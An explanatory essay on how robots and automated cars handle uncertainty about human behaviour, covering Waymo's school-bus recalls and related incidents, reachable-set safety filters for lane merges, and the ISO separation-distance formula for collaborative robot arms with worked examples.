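In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for such a bus and then drove on too early. Waymo explains why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a feature that kept them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release changed how the cars predicted the intentions of other road users, some cars wrongly determined that they were blocking the bus and drove on to get out of its way.

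The Waymo cars moved to make way for a school bus when they should have stayed where they were because its lights were flashing. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. In November 2025 it updated all 3,067 affected cars so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over moving out of another vehicle's way. As described, the update should keep a car in place even if it again misjudges what the bus is about to do.

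The incidents continued after the remedy. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading students in Austin, Texas, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator (*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). In November 2026, the regulator opened a review of 2,895 Waymo vehicles to determine whether the update had fixed the defect. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had completed the fix, according to Reuters (*US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). Investigators are still determining the causes, and the later incidents may not come from the same prediction error.

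Other events in 2026 give even less reason to blame a human model. On 23 January, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles per hour struck a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. She had crossed quickly from between two vehicles in a queue, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). NHTSA (2026) instead describes her running out from behind a double-parked SUV. Neither agency has published what the software predicted.

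Waymo also recalled cars in June because they entered freeway construction zones. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the zones and giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports two more recalls in November, over closed freeway lanes and cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals.

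Google, Zoox and Waymo described wrong predictions but did not attribute any of them to a learned reward. These cases are evidence of what happens when a car acts on a wrong prediction, whatever kind of model made it.

### Bounding behaviour instead of predicting it

A designer can also plan for everything a person could do within stated limits. The reachable set contains every position a driver could get to in a given time. If a driver is travelling at 30 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s², he will be between 26 and 31.5 metres farther along the road after one second, and between 54 and 103.5 metres after three. The range grows with the square of the time, from 5.5 metres to 49.5 metres in this case.

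A car that stays out of this set can't collide with the other driver as long as he respects the limits. The calculation doesn't use the probability that he will yield. However, Nakamura and Bansal warn that allowing for every physically possible action can make a robot far too cautious. In a merge, this approach rules out every gap, because a driver who closes in at 5 metres per second and never brakes will eventually hit the car.

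The designer has to assume that the other driver brakes at some point. If he reacts within 1 second and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more, a gap of about 8 metres is enough. If he may first accelerate at 2 m/s² for three seconds, he closes 24 metres, then another 15 while braking to match the car's speed, so the car needs a gap of 39 metres. In dense traffic, it might wait a long time for one.

A safety filter applies a bound of this kind to each command from the planner. It lets a command through if the command keeps the car out of every situation in which the driver could force a collision whatever the car did next. Otherwise, it substitutes a fallback, such as steering back into the middle lane. The car can therefore begin to move over while the gap is still uncertain, but it completes the merge only once the driver has left enough room.

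Calculating the set in advance takes a lot of computation. The traditional method divides each variable into a grid, and Nakamura and Bansal describe each car with four variables: two for position, one for direction and one for speed. With 50 grid points for each of the two cars' eight variables, there are about 39 trillion combinations. Engineers can reduce this number by tracking only the differences between the cars. They can also approximate the set with a neural network, but the network can then misclassify a dangerous situation as safe.

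### The distance around a factory robot

Industrial robots have long worked with bounds on human movement. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 specification for robots that share space with workers, sets out a minimum distance between the person and the moving robot. ISO has since incorporated its content into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2, its standard for robot installations. In simplified form, the distance is

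S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r·T_r + B + C + Z

Here v_h is the speed at which the person approaches, v_r is the robot's speed, T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot then takes to stop. B is the distance the robot travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches in before the sensors detect it, and Z allows for measurement errors. If the system doesn't measure the person's speed, the 2016 specification sets v_h to 1.6 metres per second, a brisk walk.

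Suppose a robot arm reacts in 0.1 seconds and slows down at 2.5 m/s². The installer allows 0.85 metres for reaching and 0.1 metres for measurement errors.

| Part of the distance | Arm moving at 1 m/s | Arm moving at 0.25 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Worker's approach | 0.80 m | 0.32 m |
| Arm's travel before braking | 0.10 m | 0.03 m |
| Arm's travel while braking | 0.20 m | 0.01 m |
| Reaching | 0.85 m | 0.85 m |
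| Measurement errors | 0.10 m | 0.10 m |
| Total | 2.05 m | 1.31 m |

The installer can either leave more space around the arm or run it more slowly. At full speed, the arm needs an empty circle of about 13 square metres around its moving parts, compared with 5.4 square metres at quarter speed. If the worker has to stand 1.5 metres away, the arm can move at no more than about 0.47 metres per second, so a movement that would otherwise take two seconds takes more than four. If she comes closer than 1.1 metres, the arm has to stop.

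If a model reliably predicted that a worker would stay at her bench, the designer could remove the 0.80 metres allowed for her approach, and the arm could run at full speed with her as close as 1.25 metres. But if she then walked towards the arm, the separation would be too short by the 0.80 metres the designer had removed.

### A learned model inside a bound

The installer can get some of that benefit without reducing the distance. A learned model predicts when the worker will need the shared part of the bench, and the planner schedules the arm's work elsewhere for those moments. The separation rule still applies all the time, but it rarely has to slow the arm when the prediction is right. A wrong prediction delays the work by a few seconds.

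The same arrangement changes how accurate the merging car's model has to be. Suppose that with a safety filter, a refusal leads to an abandoned merge that costs 1 instead of a payoff of −100. Trying to merge is then worth

10p − (1 − p) = 11p − 1

which is positive whenever the chance of yielding is above 1/11, or about 9%. The earlier models that put it at 0.30 and 0.95 now lead to the same plan, and with a true chance of 0.85, both have a planning loss of zero. The designer has made the outcome less sensitive to the prediction, in Markkula and Dogar's sense, without improving the model at all.

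This works only while the car has a safe fallback. The trucks ahead will eventually block the middle lane, and a car that has delayed too long can neither merge nor stop in time. The filter therefore has to check the fallback against the trucks as well as the driver. The figure of 1 for an abandoned merge should also include the loss to a driver who brakes for a car that then returns to its lane.

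Nakamura and Bansal instead derive the bound from the learned model, so the car's safety again depends on the prediction, and a late refusal can fall outside the bound. A designer who uses this method could set a minimum width that includes a late refusal and use the model only to adjust the bound beyond that minimum.

### What the bound assumes about people

A bound is also a human model, although it contains no probabilities. The bound of 1.6 metres per second assumes that nobody runs at the robot. Someone running at 3 metres per second covers 1.5 metres in the half-second the arm takes to stop, which is 0.7 metres more than the distance allows for. If she also has an arm stretched out, the allowance for reaching will not cover the shortfall.

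Bounds on people the robot can't see are even harder to choose. A child who runs out from behind a parked car at 3 m/s, and has 1.5 metres to cover before she is in the robot car's path, gets there in half a second. If the car reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s², it is guaranteed to stop by then only if it is travelling at 2.8 m/s (about 6 mph) or less. From 17 mph, it would need about 1.2 seconds. A designer who allows any higher speed than 6 mph beside parked cars is relying on a prediction that children usually won't run out.

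The fallback also depends on assumptions. Stopping is nearly always safe for a robot arm bolted to the floor, but for a car it depends on the person behind being far enough away and paying attention, which was not the case in the Zoox braking incidents. If the filter allows for the worst behavior from the cyclist and the motorcyclist at once, it may find no safe command. The freezing problem then returns while the car is moving too fast to just stop.

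A bound based only on what people can do also permits actions they dislike. If the driver reacts in 1.0 seconds, a filter with a braking limit of 8 m/s² will accept a gap of 6.6 metres and force him into an emergency stop. With a limit of 2 m/s², it will accept only gaps above 11.3 metres, which keeps his braking in the range he prefers. The designer can measure both limits on a test track by having volunteers brake as hard as they can and then as hard as they find comfortable. She should allow for slower reactions on the road, because volunteers who know they are about to brake will react faster than a driver surprised by a car cutting in.
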